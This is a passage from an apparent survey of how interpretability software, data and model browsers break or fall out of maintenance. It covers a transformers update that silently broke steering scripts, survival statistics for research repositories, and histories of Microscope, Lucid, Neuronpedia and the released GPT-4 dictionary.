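The final experiments took 57 hours on one GPU, and tests and failed runs took another 40.5. These figures exclude the time people spent on the repairs, which probably cost more than the computing.

### Two ways to read a model's activations

Interpretability code breaks easily because it depends on the internals of another program. An ordinary application sends text to a language model and gets text back, and the developers of the underlying library try to keep that exchange stable. An interpretability script reads and changes values in the middle of the computation, which the developers may rearrange at any time.

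Most researchers who work with open models get them through transformers, Hugging Face's library of model code. Interpretability libraries differ in how they use it. TransformerLens traditionally takes the weights from Hugging Face and runs them in its own version of the architecture. Every model then has the same layout and hook names, so a script written for GPT-2 needs few changes for Llama. However, somebody has to write an adaptation for each new architecture, and Dumas (2025) points out in *nnterp* that a rewritten model may differ subtly from the original.

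nnsight takes the other approach. It runs Hugging Face's own code and lets researchers read or replace values as the model runs. The model therefore behaves exactly as it does for other Hugging Face users, and researchers can study a new architecture as soon as Hugging Face supports it. But they also have to handle Hugging Face's inconsistent names. For example, the layers are at `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and at `model.model.layers` in Llama. Their scripts can also break when Hugging Face changes its code.

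Both approaches need maintenance. TransformerLens's maintainers do most of the work for that library, since they have to add each architecture. With nnsight, more of the work is left to the people who wrote the individual scripts, many of whom will have moved on to other projects.

### How one update broke working experiments

In July 2025, Hugging Face released version 4.54 of transformers. According to its *release notes* (2025), the developers had been simplifying the files that define each model and moved the code that handles optional outputs out of them. The notes don't mention a side effect that mattered to interpretability researchers. Dumas reports that layers in Llama and Qwen models, which had returned a tuple (an ordered group of values), now returned a tensor.

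Suppose a researcher wants to steer Llama 3.1 8B by adding a vector to its activations at one layer. The script processes four prompts at once, each ten tokens long, and the layer has 4,096 activations per token.

1. Before the update, the layer returned a tuple. Its first item was a tensor of size 4 × 10 × 4,096, with the activations for all four prompts.
2. The script therefore took the first item of the output and added the steering vector to it, which steered all four prompts.
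3. After the update, the layer returned the tensor itself. The first item of a tensor is its first slice, which here has size 10 × 4,096 and holds the activations for the first prompt only.
4. Adding a vector of 4,096 numbers to that slice is a valid operation, so the script ran to the end, but it steered one prompt in four.

If steering really changed the model's answer on 80% of prompts, and the answers never changed without it, the script would now report 20%. The researcher might conclude that the method was weak or had failed to transfer to a newer model.

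A quick test could easily miss the fault, because with a single prompt the first slice contains all the activations and the script gives the right answer. Other scripts would stop immediately. For example, a script that indexed by prompt, token and activation would be using three indices on an array that now had two dimensions, so Python would report an error. That is inconvenient but much safer than a wrong result that goes unnoticed. Dumas writes that the change "caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments", but does not estimate how many.

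The simplest way to repeat an old result is to install the version of transformers that the original researchers used, if they recorded it. This doesn't help anyone who wants to apply the method to a new model, because old versions lack the code for new architectures. By October 2026 the library had reached version 5.22.0, which added Mistral Large 4, according to Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026). A script that needs version 4.53 can't load that model. Lucid, an older tool for visualising image networks, has the same limitation because it depends on TensorFlow 1.

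### Tools that reduce the damage

Dumas wrote nnterp to combine TransformerLens' consistent layout with nnsight's use of the original model. It is a thin wrapper around nnsight that gives the parts of each model standard names. Its `layers_output[5]` is always a tensor, even when the underlying layer returns a tuple, so the steering script above would have worked before and after the update.

When nnterp loads a model, it also tests that outputs have the expected shapes, that changing an activation affects the model's output and, if the user needs attention weights, that they add up to one. These tests detected the change in version 4.54 on the day of its release. Dumas describes them as sanity checks, and they can miss subtle faults. Reading attention weights is especially fragile because it depends on variable names inside Hugging Face's code.

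Other libraries now depend less on a single way of loading models. The circuit-tracer library, which traces how features influence one another, began with TransformerLens and can now also use nnsight. SAELens version 6 keeps its old loading call working, which gives the owners of old scripts time to update them, but only if someone still runs the scripts and reads the warnings.

Neuronpedia has built its own engine. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes a library with 34 hook points that are the same for every architecture. By default, it runs models on vLLM, software designed to serve them quickly. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, it has over 40 times the throughput of the transformers library, which makes large recent models more practical to study. Neuronpedia compared the engine's outputs with those of other engines on more than 50 models, plans to repeat the comparisons periodically,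 and has published the scripts.

In the process, it found incorrect outputs in several of the other engines. Researchers had presumably been using some of those engines without noticing the errors, which suggests that the silent faults from version 4.54 weren't an isolated case. Neuronpedia also has a better reason than most to keep its library working, because its own website runs on it. But its priorities will therefore follow the website's needs, which may not include an old model that a few researchers still study.

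*MURANO* (Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026), from the Technical University of Darmstadt, deals with the code that connects these libraries. In a typical experiment, a researcher loads a model, records activations, finds the components that matter, changes them and measures the effect, and may use a different library for each step. *MURANO* turns these steps into standard blocks. Each block declares its inputs and outputs, and the program checks that the inputs are there before running the block. This catches a missing result or one of the wrong declared type, but not a tensor with the wrong contents.

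Makou and colleagues tested MURANO by using it to rebuild two published experiments. The first examined how GPT-2 small identifies the recipient in a sentence. The three heads that supply the right name, according to the original paper, again had the strongest effects, but one of them responded differently from the other two in a follow-up test. The second experiment changed how LLaMA-2-13B rates statements as true or false. On a scale where 1 means the change closes the whole gap between true and false statements, the effects were 0.88 and 0.98, compared with 0.85 and 0.97 in the original. Probe accuracies matched less closely, differing by up to 10.5 percentage points.

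A well-described experiment can outlast its code, and this also holds for many papers outside interpretability. Hicsonmez and colleagues cite Edward Raff's attempt to reimplement 255 machine-learning papers without consulting their code. He succeeded for 63.5% of them, and for 85% when the original authors helped. Rebuilding is less useful for a trained dictionary than for a method or a probe, because retraining the dictionary with a new seed would produce different features.

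The new tools also add dependencies. MURANO relies on nnterp, which relies on nnsight, which relies on transformers. If the maintainer of any of these packages stops work, the next change in transformers could break that package and everything that depends on it. A research group that adopts MURANO writes less code itself but relies on more outside maintainers to keep their packages up to date.

Without using any of these libraries, the makers of a probe or dictionary can protect its users by publishing a few short texts with the activations and scores that each should produce. Users can then run the texts after an update and check whether the numbers still match. The test should process at least two texts together, because the fault introduced by version 4.54 would not have appeared in a test with a single prompt.

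## Studies of how long repositories stay active

Research code needs repairs when the libraries it relies on change, so its users depend on someone maintaining it. GitHub, which hosts much open research code, publicly records the date of each commit, or saved change, to a repository. Researchers can use these dates to measure how long a repository stays active. They usually treat it as inactive after about six months without a commit.

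### Estimating lifetimes that haven't ended

Some repositories are still active when a study ends, so their full lifetimes are unknown. In an invented example of five repositories, three go inactive at 10, 25 and 40 months, and the other two are still active when last observed, at 30 and 60 months. The three completed lifetimes average 25 months, which is too low because it leaves out the oldest repository. Counting the two active repositories as if they ended when last observed raises the average to 33 months, which is still too low because both will last longer.

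Kaplan-Meier estimation, the standard method for this problem, counts each repository for exactly as long as researchers observed it. The estimated share still active starts at 1 and shrinks each time a repository goes inactive:

new estimate = old estimate × (1 − number going inactive / number still active and under observation)

| Age in months | Still active and under observation | Going inactive | Estimated share still active |
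|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 1 × 4/5 = 0.8 |
| 25 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6 |
| 40 | 2 | 1 | 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3 |

The repository last observed at month 30 counts as a survivor at months 10 and 25. It then leaves the calculation, which statisticians call censoring, so only two repositories remain at month 40. The median lifetime here is 40 months, the age at which the survival estimate first reaches 0.5 or less.

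Small samples make the result unstable. If researchers had followed the censored repository for another year and found it still active, three repositories would have remained at month 40, and the last estimate would be 0.4 instead of 0.3.

Some studies report a restricted mean, which is the average lifetime within a fixed window. It equals the area under the curve of estimates. For the five repositories and a window of 60 months, it is

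10 × 1 + 15 × 0.8 + 15 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.3 = 37 months

### Tools for testing robustness

Among tools with published survival figures, the most similar to interpretability libraries are probably those that test robustness, meaning how well a machine-learning model copes with attacks and unfamiliar inputs. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) studied 28 of them in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*. Most come from universities and have an accompanying paper. Like interpretability libraries, they must be updated as new methods appear and as the software that runs the models changes.

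Owotogbe and colleagues began with 11 tools from an earlier comparison and searched GitHub for more, keeping 17 of 334 candidates. They rejected tutorials, loose scripts and code that only reproduces one paper. On 21 January 2026, five of the 28 tools were active, with a commit to the main version of the code in the previous 180 days. Another 22 were inactive, and the owner of the remaining one had archived it, making it read-only. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of the median time before a tool goes inactive, which leaves out the archived tool, is 40.6 months. By the same method, an estimated 92% of tools are still active after one year and 30% after five.

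The paper also gives lower estimates, with a median of 34.7 months and 25.5% still active after five years. The two medians differ by almost exactly 180 days, so the lower estimates probably measure lifetime up to the last commit and the higher ones up to the end of the waiting period. A tool whose commits all fell on one day would have a lifetime of zero by the first measure and 180 days by the second. With a sample of 27, the five-year figure in either set has a margin of error of at least ±17 percentage points.

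In the lower set of estimates, 46.8% of repositories are still active after three years and 25.5% after five. A tool that has already lasted three years therefore has about a 54% chance (25.5/46.8) of lasting another two.

#### What "inactive" covers

The number of tools counted as active depends heavily on the cut-off. Six of the 22 inactive tools had their last commit in 2025, so they had gone without a commit for between six months and a little over a year. With a one-year cut-off, as many as 11 of the 28 tools would have counted as active instead of five.

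A repository can also receive new commits after years without any. FAT Forensics is a toolbox for checking the fairness and transparency of models, and "interpretability" is one of its tags on GitHub. In August 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a website that collects data on repositories, listed its last push (an upload of commits) as June 2023. A later record there shows a push in April 2026. The two-year gap therefore didn't mean the project was dead, although one push doesn't prove that regular upkeep has resumed.

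Other inactive tools may be finished. Owotogbe and colleagues stress that a tool with no recent commits may still be stable and useful, and they call a project "abandoned" only if its owners have said it is or have archived it. Commit dates don't show whether the code still runs; that requires a test like those in the previous section.

A tool's popularity is a poor guide to whether it is still maintained. CleverHans, a library for attacking models to find their weaknesses, has over 6,400 GitHub stars, more than any other tool in the study. Its commits began in 2016 and stopped in 2023, but another 221 people starred it in 2025. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox has fewer stars but was still active. IBM had transferred it to a foundation for open-source AI projects in 2020, which may have helped keep it active, though one case can't show that.

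Slow issue closure is also an unreliable sign that a repository is becoming inactive. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox took 173 days on average to close a reported issue, about twice as long as CleverHans. Busy projects can be slower because they receive more reports, including difficult ones that stay open for months.

Owotogbe and colleagues also compared active and inactive tools on 12 measures. Six still differed after a correction for the number of tests, including commits and contributors over the previous two years. Those two differences are not very informative, because a tool without recent commits is inactive by definition and will usually have few recent contributors too.

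In their search of issues and proposed code changes, "API" (the interface through which programs call each other) appeared in 320 records and "deprecation" (the phasing out of old functions) in 104. Records that mentioned a changelog (a list of changes between versions) typically closed within two days, while those about backward compatibility took a median of 33 days. Only 15 closed records concerned backward compatibility, but the difference makes sense, because adding a line to a changelog is quick, while keeping users' old scripts working requires design decisions.

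### Fairness tools

The robustness study adapts methods from *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (2025), in which Mim, Vares and colleagues examined about 60 tools for detecting and reducing bias in machine-learning models. They classified 32% as active, 63% as inactive and 5% as archived. They trained a classifier on 1,003 repositories that earlier researchers had labelled, rather than applying a fixed rule, so some of the labels may be wrong.

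Mim and colleagues reported that 53% of the projects went inactive within three years. The lower set of estimates for robustness tools gives the same figure, with 46.8% still active at three years. The match is encouraging, but Mim and colleagues measured the time between first and last commits and did not use a survival estimate. Many of their active projects were only one to three years old, and a plain percentage can't account for projects that have not yet reached three years.

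Projects from companies and other organisations outside universities had the steadiest activity. Active projects had about 14 more contributors on average than inactive ones. Owners had made a slightly larger share of the commits in inactive projects, but the difference was not statistically significant. It would fit the idea that a tool is more likely to become inactive when it depends on one person.

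Interest in a tool can also rise long after its release. Activity on two company projects, one for testing language models and one for making their output safer, surged in 2023 and 2024 as chatbots became popular. A new generation of models can therefore renew interest in a tool as well as make it obsolete, at least when the tool is meant for that kind of model.

### Scientific software

Results for scientific software in general are more encouraging. In *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned*, Malviya Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues (2025) collected 18,247 projects from an archive of public code. They used language models to classify the projects by scientific field and role, based on their description files. They counted a project as abandoned if it had no commits in the last six months of the data.

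The restricted mean lifetime of the repositories was 6.44 years within a 15-year window. It was 3.94 years for code written for a particular publication, 6.52 years for tools that serve one field, and 7.44 years for infrastructure shared by several fields. Across fields, the mean ranged from 5.74 years in computer science, the field closest to interpretability, to 7.91 years in mathematics.

#### Factors that go with long or short lives

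Malviya Thakur and colleagues then estimated how each factor changes the hazard, which is the risk that a project still active today goes inactive in the next short period. A hazard ratio of 0.55 means that the risk is 55% as high at every age, with the other measured factors held equal. It can be converted into survival:

share active with the factor = (share active without it) ^ (hazard ratio)

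At the age when half of the comparison projects are still active, a ratio of 0.55 gives 0.5^0.55, or 68%.

| Factor | Hazard ratio | Share still active when half of the comparison projects are |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, compared with code for one publication | 0.55 | 68% |
| Tools for one field, compared with code for one publication | 0.66 | 63% |
| Government participants | 0.86 | 55% |
| Description mentions a publication or funding | 0.90 | 54% |
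| Scientific software, compared with similar non-scientific software | 0.92 | 53% |
| Academic participants | 1.08 | 47% |

The role of the software makes far more difference than who takes part. Downstream users, meaning other projects that import the code, are also associated with a longer life (hazard ratio 0.78), as are larger core teams. Projects that rely heavily on upstream packages had a higher hazard (ratio 1.12), but this result was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. Malviya Thakur and colleagues still think it is probably real, because earlier studies found the same.

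The comparison group was 36,494 non-scientific projects with similar numbers of commits and authors and similar starting dates. The scientific projects lasted slightly longer, contrary to what many researchers expect. The table shows that 53% of them were still active, compared with 50% of the other projects.

These ratios don't establish that any factor makes a project last longer. Having downstream users may help a project last, but a project that lasts longer also has more time to attract users. Government participation might bring stable funding, or government laboratories might join projects that already look durable. Malviya Thakur and colleagues suggest that academic projects suffer when students and postdoctoral researchers move on, which is plausible, but a ratio of 1.08 is a small effect. They identified academics and government staff by email addresses ending in .edu and .gov.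 Most universities and governments outside the United States use other endings, so the study would miss many of their developers.

Newer projects had a much higher risk of abandonment than older ones, with a hazard ratio of 1.86 for the starting year. The way Malviya Thakur and colleagues chose their sample offers a simpler explanation than the one they raise, a possible change in open-source culture. They included only projects with a commit after November 2018, so a project that began in 2008 had to last ten years to be included, while one that began in 2018 could qualify within its first year. The old projects in the sample are therefore mostly survivors, which would make newer ones look short-lived by comparison and raise the overall average of 6.44 years.

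### Why the estimates clash

The robustness tools have a median lifetime of about three years, while the scientific projects have a mean lifetime of more than six. Both studies count a project as inactive after a gap of about six months, so the definition of inactivity can't explain much of the difference. Comparing a median with a mean explains some of it, because a few very old projects raise a mean more than a median.

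Most of the difference probably comes from the samples. Malviya Thakur and colleagues wanted software meant to endure, so they required more than 300 commits, at least three authors and more than six consecutive months of activity. Only 11 of the 28 robustness tools have over 300 commits. Those 11 span 4.7 years on average, compared with 1.6 for the other 17, based on the calendar years of their first and last commits. Commits accumulate with time, so a minimum number of commits selects projects that have already been active for a long time.

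Both studies also leave out most of the code that researchers upload once, alongside a paper. Hasselbring, Carr and colleagues (2019), in *FAIR and Open Computer Science Research Software*, included such code among more than 5,000 repositories with links to publications, and some of the lifetimes they found were very short:

| How the repository is linked to a publication | Median time from first to last commit |
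|---|---|
| Cites a publication (mainly computational science) | 15 days |
| Appears in a preprint (mainly AI) | 8 months |
| Appears in a computer-science publication from the ACM, a professional society | 5 years |

A third of the repositories in the first row had a lifetime of less than a day. Hasselbring and colleagues suspect that many researchers develop their code privately, publish it with the paper and never update the public copy.

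The eight-month figure for AI preprints understates how long their repositories stay active. Three-quarters of them had been active within the past year, the study's cut-off for counting a repository as active, so most had not yet reached the end of their lifetimes when Hasselbring and colleagues measured them. A Kaplan-Meier estimate would treat these repositories as censored and give a longer median.

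The five-year figure has a different problem, because a paper may link to software its authors didn't write. Hasselbring and colleagues mention a study of Guava, a Google library, by researchers who didn't help develop it. Alrashedy and Binjahlan found that only about a tenth of the GitHub links in software engineering papers led to repositories released by the papers' own authors. The median may therefore partly describe large company projects that researchers studied or used.

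Alrashedy and Binjahlan also studied interactions between outsiders and research repository authors. About two-thirds of the repositories had none. When people reported problems, many authors replied weeks or months later, or never. A repository can have recent commits and still offer little help to other users, since the commits may only serve its owner's next paper.

### Model repositories on Hugging Face

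Dictionaries and probes consist mainly of weights, and many are hosted on Hugging Face rather than GitHub. Hugging Face repositories have far fewer commits. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (Castaño, Franch and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 380,000 models in November 2023. The median model had three commits, and 71% had fewer than five. The median gap between commits was 27 minutes, which suggests that many developers upload everything in one sitting and don't return.

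The average was higher, at about seven commits, partly because some programs save a new copy of a model at every step of training. One repository had 97,237 commits. When commits are automated in this way, a long history is little evidence of maintenance.

Castaño and colleagues also used an algorithm to divide the models into two groups by activity. It put 16% in a high-maintenance group, averaging 29 commits each, and nearly all the rest in a low-maintenance group, averaging three. The high-maintenance group had many more downloads. But the algorithm had to produce two groups whatever the data looked like, so "low maintenance" means less active than other models, not necessarily neglected.

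A follow-up study, *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues, 2024), used a language model to classify 235,128 commits from 50,000 of these models. The most common types of commit involved the training setup, output files and project information. Fewer than 1,000 commits added or removed a software dependency, which takes up much of the effort in maintaining code.

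#### Why weights need fewer updates than code

The code that loads a weights file calls functions from other libraries, so it has to change when they do. The file itself is a table of numbers, which a new library version can't change. For example, when SAELens changed its loading call, every script that used the old call eventually needed updating, but the dictionaries' weights did not.

Fixing a bug in code often takes a few edited lines, while fixing a flaw in a dictionary usually requires retraining it, and the maker may publish the retrained version as a new release. Edits to the main weight file in a model's repository become less common over time.

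The 180-day rule would therefore classify most dictionaries as inactive six months after their release, including those that still work with their original model. For weights, it makes more sense to check whether the files are still available, load in current software, and give the expected results on a few test inputs.

When makers do replace weights, a commit hash is usually the only way to identify the earlier version. Only about 550 of the 380,000 models had any releases tagged with a version name, such as "v1.0".

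### Estimates for interpretability tools

None of these studies samples interpretability tools as a group, and there is no established count of interpretability repositories that are still active. Owotogbe and colleagues' method would be a reasonable way to produce one. A researcher could start with well-known libraries such as TransformerLens and SAELens, search GitHub for their names and import statements, and record the first and last commits of every tool found.

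Their search kept only the ten most-starred repositories for each term, along with ten results from a code search. Unmaintained tools are likely to have few stars, so a count of interpretability tools with the same limit could make the field look healthier than it is. A new count would need to include results further down the list. It would also need separate figures for libraries, code for single papers, and weights, because a year without commits means something different for each.

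Based on the robustness tools, which provide the best rough estimate for now, a new library from a research group has about an even chance of becoming inactive within three to three and a half years. A library with several regular contributors and other tools built on top of it is more like the scientific infrastructure projects, so it will probably stay active longer. The code behind a single probing paper is closer to the repositories that Hasselbring and colleagues studied, and its users should expect to maintain their own copy from the start.

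## Histories of individual browsers and releases

Commit dates show when work on a tool stopped, but not why or whether someone else took it over. Following a few well-known releases from their launch helps answer those questions. The oldest of these releases deal with image networks, which many interpretability researchers studied before they turned to language models.

### OpenAI Microscope and Lucid

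In April 2020, OpenAI launched Microscope, a website with pictures of what individual neurons (the units of a network) respond to in well-known image-recognition networks. The pictures came from feature visualisation, in which a program starts with random pixels and repeatedly makes small changes to activate a chosen neuron more strongly. The resulting image may be full of wheels or fur, which suggests what the neuron detects. Visitors could also see the training images that activated each neuron most.

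OpenAI expected the site's main value to come from comparing the same models over many years of research, Synced (2020) reported at the launch. In the launch post, OpenAI's *Microscope*, the developers stress that every neuron has its own link. They give the example of a claim that neuron 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1, a Google image network, detects cars by combining a wheel detector and a window detector from layer 4b. Readers could follow links to all three neurons and judge the claim for themselves. A link also showed which of the five versions of InceptionV1 the author meant. Users of dictionaries face the same checkpoint problem today. The site also saved other researchers computing time, since visualising networks systematically can take hundreds of GPU hours.

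The first release covered eight or nine networks (the launch post gives both numbers), and OpenAI planned to add other models and techniques "in the coming months". By late 2023 the collection covered 13 models, all of them for images.

OpenAI made every visualisation with Lucid, an open library that Google had announced in 2018 in a Google Research post, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. Lucid ran on version 1 of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, and according to its README doesn't support version 2. Volunteers maintained the library and could offer little technical support.

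Lucid's tutorials ran on Colab, Google's service for running code in a web browser, so beginners needed no setup. After Colab made TensorFlow 2 its default, users could still get TensorFlow 1 by adding one line to a notebook. That stopped working when Google dropped TensorFlow 1 from Colab, which Colab's release notes list under 11 August 2022. Someone then moved a copy of Lucid to TensorFlow 2, citing Colab's change in the copy's GitHub README.

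The original library received its last push in February 2023, and its owner has archived it. It still had 4,683 stars and 85 open issues in January 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms. The tutorials were still correct, but they had relied on a free service, and the company behind it had no particular reason to keep an old framework running for them.

Microscope's pictures were finished images, so visitors could view them without a working copy of Lucid, but anyone adding a network to the collection by the same method needed one. This pattern is common among browsers. The stored pages can stay useful for years after the software that produced them has stopped running, but nothing new can be added to the collection.

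#### Lucent, the PyTorch version

Lim Swee Kiat, a developer with no connection to Lucid's team, started a PyTorch version called Lucent in May 2020, about a month after Microscope opened. Lucent didn't depend on TensorFlow, and most current interpretability code uses PyTorch. According to Lucent's documentation, a second developer later documented and extended the code.

piwheels' *torch-lucent* lists nine packaged releases of Lucent within a year and none after 1 May 2021. Ecosyste.ms' *Lucent* records a push to the code in March 2025, when the README still described Lucent as "pre-alpha". People who install the package in the usual way therefore get code from 2021 alongside much newer versions of the libraries it uses.

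The maker of one GitHub fork (an independently edited copy) of Lucent writes that the original "seems to be abandoned" and no longer works with Colab's default libraries, and suspects that newer versions of PyTorch and of kornia, an image-processing library, are the cause. The push in March 2025 is some evidence that the original isn't abandoned, but it doesn't settle whether the fault remains. Lucent avoided the end of TensorFlow 1 but then ran into ordinary changes in PyTorch. Another research project keeps a copy of Lucent in its code, including the installation file, G-Node's *setup.py*. This protects the project if Lucent disappears, but not from changes in PyTorch.

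Feature visualisation is easy to rebuild. In 2021, a participant in an AI safety course wrote a version from scratch, described in *CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code*, despite knowing of both Microscope and Lucid. Akanksha Devkar has also rebuilt the browser, publishing a new microscope for InceptionV1 on Hugging Face. Its pages, such as *conv2d0 · Channel 0*, show a synthetic image with the ten photographs that most activate a neuron.

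Another outsider's collection, *clip-microscope-imagenet* on Hugging Face, has up to 100 photographs for each of 2,560 neurons in a version of CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text. Its example code has the placeholder "your-username" instead of the account name, so it won't load any pictures until the user corrects it. Devkar chose InceptionV1, a 2014 network that researchers still study long after people stopped using it to classify photographs.

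### GPT-2's neurons: OpenAI's explanations and Neuroscope

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, made a similar resource for language models. His website, Neuroscope, showed the passages that most activated each neuron, and visitors had to work out for themselves what the passages had in common. In 2023, OpenAI researchers gave this job to GPT-4. The method, from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, has four steps:

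1. Show GPT-4 some passages along with the activation of one GPT-2 neuron on each token.
2. Ask it for a short explanation of what makes the neuron active.
3. Give GPT-4 only the explanation and have it estimate the neuron's activations on a set of passages.
4. Score the explanation by the correlation between the estimated and the real activations.

Suppose the real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 10 and 2, and the estimates are 0, 2, 8 and 2. Both sets average 3. The products of the paired differences from the average add up to 48, and the squared differences add up to 68 for the real activations and 36 for the estimates, so the correlation is 48/√(68 × 36) = 0.97. Checking a score this way requires both the recorded activations and the explanation, so OpenAI's release was only useful to people who could load both.

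One early user complained that the demonstration notebooks didn't work at all, that six reported issues had been open since May, and that the code kept pointing to a data server on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The user wanted to know how OpenAI had arrived at the neurons in its tools, but found only recorded activations.

The data may have been easier to reach than the code suggested. The maker of another GitHub fork wrote a new loading function that worked without an Azure account. If no other change was needed, the problem was a few lines of code, like the missing bracket that kept one notebook in Bai and colleagues' study from opening. Someone still had to find and correct those lines, and the original team was soon gone. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) call it the "departed but not forgotten" OpenAI interpretability team in their December course page, *Automated Interpretability*.

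By then the data was also on Neuronpedia, which Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small. It used OpenAI's data and code together with data from Neuroscope. According to Lin, William Saunders, one of the researchers who worked on the explanations, advised him informally. Lin had also contributed fixes and new functions to OpenAI's public code. He was therefore much better placed to reuse the release than the user who couldn't get past the notebooks.

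Neuronpedia still had pages for GPT-2 neurons in 2025, with labels made using OpenAI's method and newer language models. Not all the labels are informative. The one for neuron 2991 in the first layer is GPT-4 Turbo's reply that there isn't enough information because all the activations are zero. A count of stored explanations would presumably include this reply.

### Neuronpedia

#### From a game to a research tool

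Neuronpedia began as a game in which players wrote explanations for neurons, a language model scored them, and players competed on leaderboards. It had pixel art and an item shop to keep players interested. Lin reports that players submitted over 10,000 explanations and that half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. Lin acknowledged at the time that the scores used only the known passages where a neuron was most active, and that the game didn't recalculate old scores when a more strongly activating passage turned up. A good score was therefore weaker evidence of how the neuron behaved on other text.

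A visitor to Lin's page on Manifund, a charitable funding site, asked how naming neurons would help AI safety and why a network couldn't write the explanations itself. Lin replied that GPT-4's explanations weren't very good and that lessons from GPT-2 small might apply to larger models. His reasoning was sensible in 2023, but he dropped the neuron-naming game within a year because it helped with only one part of one research question.

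Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher who had trained dictionaries on GPT-2 small, prompted the change of direction. In early 2024, Lin and Bloom put about 295,000 features from those dictionaries on the site, and in March they opened an API so that other programs could request the data. They expected some of the tools they built to be useful only briefly, perhaps until researchers had settled a particular question.

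#### Running out of money

In early 2024, Lin was doing all the programming, design, testing, fundraising and user support, and working more than 70 hours a week. Relying on one person was risky. After he announced a browser for an OpenAI dictionary, someone ran many searches at once while he was asleep, which triggered a known software bug and crashed the server (Lin 2024, comment in *Exploring OpenAI's Latent Directions*).

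His request on Manifund was for $250,000 to run Neuronpedia for a year, which he described as close to the minimum:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Taxes | $90,000 a year |
| Servers and databases | $3,000 to $5,000 a month |
| Contractors and other help | $3,000 a month |
| Lin's living costs | $5,000 to $7,000 a month |

Servers and databases cost $36,000 to $60,000 a year, at most 24% of the total. Most of the money was for people, so free hosting would have solved only a small part of the problem.

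Small grants had paid for the first months. Austin Chen of Manifund gave $2,500 for work already done, which he estimated would have cost $10,000 to $20,000 at market rates. By 9 February 2024 the money had run out, and Lin was paying for the site himself. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund focused on risks from advanced AI, then provided a year of support. If Lin had taken another job before that grant, the site would probably have closed, because its code wasn't public and nobody else was running it.

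#### Opening the code and data

Lin and his collaborators removed much of that risk in March 2025, when they published Neuronpedia's code and over four terabytes of data. Anyone can now run a copy of the site, import the exported activations and explanations, and add their own dictionaries. They can also export data from their copy for others to use.

Lin put most major changes on hold for about two months to reorganise and document the code for release. He expected to be more careful with later changes to the database, because they could now break other people's copies. He thought the biggest risk was that outsiders would find the code too poorly documented or structured to use. In the near term, he expected his own team to keep doing most of the work on research collaborations.

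Neuronpedia's data has a public copy, so it is unlikely to vanish with the website. Anyone replacing the site would still have to learn the code and pay for servers that can run language models, since visitors test features on new text. Each feature has its own link, as each neuron did in Microscope. If the original address stopped working, links to features in papers would break, even if the same pages were online elsewhere.

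#### Who pays for it now

By 2026, Neuronpedia listed Decode Research, Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Anthropic and Manifund among its supporters. This is a much safer position than in early 2024, but several of these funders support interpretability because they want advanced AI to be safe. If they decided that dictionaries contribute little to safety, more than one might withdraw at about the same time. Anthropic also made many of the releases featured on the site.

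Individual donors seem to contribute little. *Decode*, the donation page for both Neuronpedia and SAELens, raises money through a host organisation called Ashgro. It shows one donor, David Chanin, who also made five of the releases in Neuronpedia's catalogue. Because the browser and the library share a fundraising page, a shortage of money could affect both.

Lin is the only person named in Neuronpedia's description of who is behind it, which also lists its funders. Others work with him, and outsiders can now contribute code. But no other organisation has yet shown that it can run the whole service, and until one does, Neuronpedia's future depends heavily on whether Lin stays.

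### Dictionaries for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet

In June 2024, OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* described a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. Anthropic had published a similar study of Claude 3 Sonnet the month before, with dictionaries of up to about 34 million features. Both companies let outsiders view features in a browser but released neither the models' weights nor these dictionaries.

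OpenAI's announcement also covered dictionaries for GPT-2 small, whose weights anyone can download. The same team therefore released results from similar methods on the same day, with very different possibilities for reuse:

| What an outsider could do | GPT-2 small | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Look at features and example passages | Yes | Yes |
| Download the dictionary | Yes | No |
| Obtain the model's activations on new text | Yes | No |
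| Test a label or retrain the dictionary | Yes | No |

OpenAI displayed a GPT-4 feature labeled as responding to phrases about things, especially people, being flawed. The example passages, about imperfect days, faulty software and corrupt churches, fit that label. To test it, a researcher would need to measure how strongly the feature activates on new passages. GPT-4's users could get text from the model but not its activations, so they couldn't have run this test even with a copy of the dictionary.

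Outside tests were desirable because OpenAI, by its own account, had no good way to check its interpretations of the features. It also acknowledged that many features were hard to interpret and that some were active on text unrelated to their apparent meaning. The dictionary also missed much of what GPT-4 had learned. When the researchers passed GPT-4's activations through it, the model performed only as well as one trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

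OpenAI replaced GPT-4 in ChatGPT in April 2025, and Anthropic retired Claude 3 Sonnet in July. Outside researchers had never been able to apply the dictionaries, which limited what they lost. But while GPT-4 was available, anyone could run a weaker check by asking it about flawed people or faulty software and seeing whether its answers gave any support to OpenAI's account of the feature. Without the model, researchers have only the examples that the company chose to publish.

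How much the companies' own researchers lose depends on whether they have kept both the model and the dictionary. Promises to preserve model weights would help, but a company that kept only the weights would have to train a new dictionary and label its features again.

The GPT-2 small dictionaries have stayed useful for longer than those for GPT-4. Neuronpedia still listed them in 2026, and researchers can still run the model checkpoint they were trained on. For GPT-4, outsiders could mainly reuse the training method. OpenAI released the code so that others could train large dictionaries on their own models, which is valuable in a field that keeps changing models. But nobody outside the company can use that code to check the 16 million GPT-4 features.

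### Papers with Code

A browser can disappear even with a rich company behind it, as Papers with Code, a much larger service, did. Launched in 2018, it linked machine-learning papers to code and collected their results in tables, so visitors could see which model did best on a given task. Many people who hadn't written the papers contributed to it.

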